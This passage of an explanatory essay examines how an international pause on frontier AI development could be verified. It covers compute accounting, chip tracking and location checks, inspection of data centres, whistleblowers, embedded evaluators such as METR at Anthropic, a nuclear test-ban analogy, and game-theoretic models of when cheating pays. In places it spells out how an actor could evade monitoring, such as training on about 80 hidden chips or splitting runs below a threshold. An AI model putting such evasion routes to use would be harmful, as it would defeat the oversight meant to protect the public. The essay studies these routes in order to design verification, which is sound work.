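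Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the employees' statement, finds such accusations unfair. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he writes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. Anthropic's behaviour gives his view some support, since the company kept arguing for a slowdown after its shares had started trading, when it no longer needed cover for a listing.

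Even sincere people can propose a rule that benefits their employer, so the rule's effects matter more than their motives. A pause could save the leading companies billions of dollars on training, keep their current models the best on the market for longer, and require audits that they can easily afford but newcomers would struggle to pay for.

Whether the leaders gain overall from a pause depends on who else has to stop. If only the companies at the frontier pause, their rivals catch up and the leaders lose, which is why Anthropic warned investors about pauses. If every lab has to pause, as the conditional promise requires, the followers can't catch up and the leaders keep their position. Covering every lab makes a pause effective, but it also strengthens the objection that it favors incumbents.

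Legislators could reduce this advantage without giving up the pause. They could let smaller companies continue to train models well below the frontier, as several of the compute limits would, and regulate the prices that the leaders charge while nobody can compete with their best models. Ramos proposes that governments call the pause, which would remove the suspicion that companies had designed it for themselves and most of the antitrust problem. She also wants governments to use the time to build an independent oversight institution with enough expertise to judge the companies' claims.

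## How could anyone check that a pause is being kept?

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes him to argue for verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

Inspectors would have to check different things depending on how the agreement defines the pause. For a limit on training compute, they would count chips and the hours they ran, but for a limit on using AI to build AI, they would have to find out what a company had recently used its models for.

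### What an inspector would look for

Inspectors can check a limit on training compute largely without reading code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could keep a register of its jobs, let inspectors test it, and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 1,000 chips has about 8.8 million chip-hours in a year. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 0.7 million chip-hours, or 8% of the total. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account convincingly for more than 92% of the site's chip-hours.

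To check a capability threshold, inspectors need the model itself and evidence that it is the one the company really uses. Secure hardware could provide that evidence without revealing the weights, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests also using capability tests to detect possible breaches. If a pause has frozen both compute and research, scores should stop rising, so inspectors could investigate any unexplained jump.

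Inspectors would need the most access to check a limit on using AI to build AI. They would have to examine research code, experiment records and logs of what the models did. Scher suggests that an AI could screen the code and report only suspected breaches, which would protect trade secrets. But someone would have to check that the AI was competent and that the company had shown it everything.

How easily an inspector can check a pause depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, so an inspector has to judge what each piece of work was for. If the rule forbade every use of a new model for 14 days, the inspector would need only the date training finished and a record of who used the model afterwards. This would be much easier to check, but it would also lock out the safety researchers.

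Inspectors can check a limit on chip production without seeing any models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that satellite images and electricity use can show whether a chip factory has shut down, and that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. If factories could keep making inference-only chips, as in the hardwired pause, inspectors would also have to study the chip designs or take sample chips apart.

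| Limit on | What an inspector would observe | How intrusive | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, electricity use, records of each job | Moderate: access to data centres, but little code | Undeclared chips; gains from better methods or longer reasoning |
| Capability | Test results from the model itself | High: access to unreleased models | Hidden models; abilities the testers fail to draw out |
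| AI-built AI | Research code, experiment records, logs of models' work | Very high: access to most of a company's research | Research on undeclared chips; ideas that staff remember and use later |
| Chip production | Factories, their equipment and the chips that leave them | Low for AI companies, high for chipmakers | Chips already sold |

Anna's ban on large training runs is therefore easier to check than the limit Ben wants on AI research, provided inspectors know where the chips are.

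### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show which building it is in. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, about 5% of the total. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. A tenth of the missing chips, working together, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

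New chips are easier to track, because inspectors can record each one as it leaves the factory. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari expects a software version of this check to be ready fairly soon and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

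Governments have a reason to develop these checks even without a pause, because they already want to know whether exported chips have reached forbidden buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also describes a new idea, in which the seller asks a customer to return a particular chip at short notice. A customer who no longer had the chip couldn't comply.

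The alternative to tracking chips is to search for the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner is trying to hide it.

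### What sixteen chips can do

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If each completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they complete 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP they need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

To reach 10²² FLOP they need a hundredth of that time, about 18 days. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, two years for the larger amount and one week for 10²² FLOP, because they assume each chip runs at its maximum speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips usually run much slower than that in real training runs.

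The next table extends the calculation to other limits and compares the number of chips needed with how easily outsiders could find them.

| Limit (FLOP) | Time for 16 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year | How visible a site of that size is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 1 | Not visible from outside |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 8 | Not visible from outside |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | About 80 | Fits in a shipping container |
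| 10²⁵ | 50 years | About 800 | Looks like many ordinary buildings |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | About 80,000 | Usually visible from space |

Governments could check a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP mainly by looking for large buildings, but that wouldn't be enough for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen hidden chips would be too slow to be much of a threat, but 80, about 0.0004% of the world's frontier AI chips, could exceed the lower limit within a year. Checking that limit therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory and on people reporting secret projects.

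A limit of 10²² FLOP can't be policed outside declared sites, because the draft lets anyone own up to 16 chips, enough to exceed the limit in 18 days. Requiring approval for runs above that size still makes sense, because inspectors can enforce the rule in the large data centres they already watch. To make an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP take five years, governments would have to monitor every cluster with more than a sixth of a chip's computing power. They would be inspecting home computers long before the threshold fell that low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s, so the 16-chip allowance already equals about 50 gaming cards.

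Better training methods make the problem worse. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after three years 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about 67 days instead of five years. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, they could do it in less than two days.

### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest check is to visit. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, and they could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The disadvantage is that a government has to let foreigners into its data centres, perhaps including military ones.

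Inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. Electricity use gives a clue, because training draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but climate simulation does too. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Software that also analyses network traffic and memory use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs. Inspectors could use those flags to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone. The 95% figure comes from data centres whose owners were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on owners who are trying to mislead it.

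Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by letting small groups of chips communicate quickly among themselves but allowing only a slow connection to the outside. During training, these groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, and one full update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes. The answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes, so the chips could still answer users over the slow connection. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment. But researchers are learning to train models over slow connections and have already done so for models with up to 10 billion parameters, so this check will probably get weaker.

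Inspectors could also check a random sample of chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip regularly record a fingerprint of the model it is training, which inspectors could then examine. A large run uses many chips, so a modest sample will probably include one of them. To have a 90% chance of catching each run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days, inspectors would need about 77,000 samples a year if the world had 10 million chips. For runs the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would need 2.4 million. Shavit concluded that a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The world now has about 20 million chips, so inspectors would need about twice as many samples.

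Chips don't yet keep such records in a form that rival governments would trust. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms that Ansari reviewed, the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count their operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

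### People who would know

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most useful tools for finding secret projects, and governments already have both. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so colleagues might notice if many of the best suddenly disappeared into an unnamed project. Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

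Scher proposes encouraging informants to come forward by offering them and their families rewards and asylum. He cites as a model the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These incentives would work less well once AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project.

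Informants also need someone who will act on what they report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever used this right. An AI treaty could grant excellent inspection powers that also go unused because governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with its consent. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI, and Anthropic put the idea into practice on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

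Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes terms under which METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those for METR's study of AI-assisted research, in which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public.

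METR's access still has gaps. Anthropic's staff aren't allowed to share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture with METR. If those details include the number of parameters, METR can't use the standard formula to check a claim about training compute, but it could still estimate the compute from the number of chips and the length of the run.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they can't audit a frontier laboratory, since reading the company's internal reports would take up most of their time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams and have been examined for decades. He is right about a general audit, but six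 people could more easily check a narrow promise, such as one to postpone a training run.

But they could do this only at Anthropic. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators invited by a company can't search for a rival's hidden data centre, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement. Under a binding pause, a government would have to guarantee their access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done something similar since 1978 by stationing full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant.

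### The test ban and the undefined explosion

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but doesn't define "explosion". The United States reads this as a ban on any experiment that starts a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. On that reading, a laboratory may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives if no such reaction follows. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to this standard, and Russia denied it.

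A worldwide network of stations monitors ground vibrations, sounds and traces of radioactive material. It is very good at detecting nuclear explosions equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and often detects much smaller ones, but it would almost certainly miss an underground experiment whose nuclear reaction released as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. Better instruments or inspectors at the site might detect such an experiment, but two governments could still look at the same recording and disagree about whether it showed an "explosion" and therefore a breach.

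An AI pause could fail because nobody detects a breach or because inspectors disagree about what counts as one. If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and someone completes one on 80 hidden chips, the run is clearly a breach, but nobody sees it. If a company carries out ten post-training runs on the same model, each just below the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can see all ten and still disagree about whether the limit applies to the total. More inspectors would help find the hidden chips, but only clearer wording would help settle the disagreement about the total.

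Some rules depend on things inspectors can't observe and are also open to interpretation. Anthropic's wait requires inspectors to know what a piece of research is "aimed at", which they can't observe. Even if they could, the company and its critics might disagree about whether better code checking counts.

The test ban has been useful even though it doesn't define "explosion". It has never formally come into force, but in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. Everyone agrees that a large test is an explosion, and very small experiments are much less useful for developing new weapons. AI offers less room for such vagueness because small experiments can produce the training methods that make the next large model more dangerous, so a dispute about what counts as small could matter a great deal.

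### Why the time to respond gets shorter

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, examines how long two countries could keep a pause if each might secretly resume development. In its scenario, the leader is six months ahead. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so if the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up.

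Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project catches up with the leader faster the later it starts. It takes 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader has to discover the project and respond within that time.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Let *p* be the probability that this happens. Cheating is then worth

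*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2,

which is no better than 2.5 once *p* reaches about 32%.

If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating when *m* × *w* is about 0.383. Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a joint pause raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the leader needs at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The time available falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

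| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

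Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. He also assumes that the leader's own secret project would always take 12 months to give it a decisive advantage. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation would be possible only until month 12.4. But cooperation could also be easier than in the model, because Gan assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but still reaches the most advanced AI second. A government that cared only about reaching it first would have less reason to cheat.

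At 32%, this monitoring deters a government that weighs costs and benefits as Gan describes, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. Scher and colleagues, who fear human extinction, would want that chance to be much lower. To keep it below 10% even at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 per month, more than three times what the countries in Gan's example would pay for.

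Gan also assumes that nobody disputes what the inspectors find. If the definition of a pause were vague, the two governments might spend a month arguing about whether a finding was a breach. This would have the same effect as responding a month late, which in the example would end cooperation about four months earlier.

### Could governments lose the option altogether?

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks what could make a halt impossible before governments even decide that they want one. Assuming a system like the draft by Scher and colleagues, Barnett describes four ways to lose the option:

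- Chips spread so widely that governments can't find or monitor enough of them.
- Better methods let developers train dangerous models with little compute, or across many small sites.
- Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one.
- Public dependence on AI, company lobbying or hostility between countries makes a halt politically impossible.

Some obstacles to a verifiable pause are easier to undo than others. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but collecting chips scattered across many countries would be difficult. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model.

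If a dangerous model were created, inspectors would have to monitor inference on very small clusters, where hidden chips are hardest to find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so even an honest company couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy.

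Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly dangerous one, and assumes that no existing model meets this definition. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double Anthropic's pace weakens that assumption. If some companies already have such models, a pause in which inspectors check only training would start too late by Barnett's standard.

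Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first dangerous one. Barnett therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear, by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring technology, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

Kapoor and Narayanan would probably object that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution, since nobody can show that a precaution is too early. The objection is stronger against restrictions on research than against most of Barnett's immediate proposals. Registering chips and reporting capabilities would let companies keep developing AI, and governments could also use the information to enforce export controls or investigate accidents. Limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which Barnett also suggests,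 would be more burdensome, because universities and small companies would have to rent computing power from the large firms that a pause is meant to restrain.
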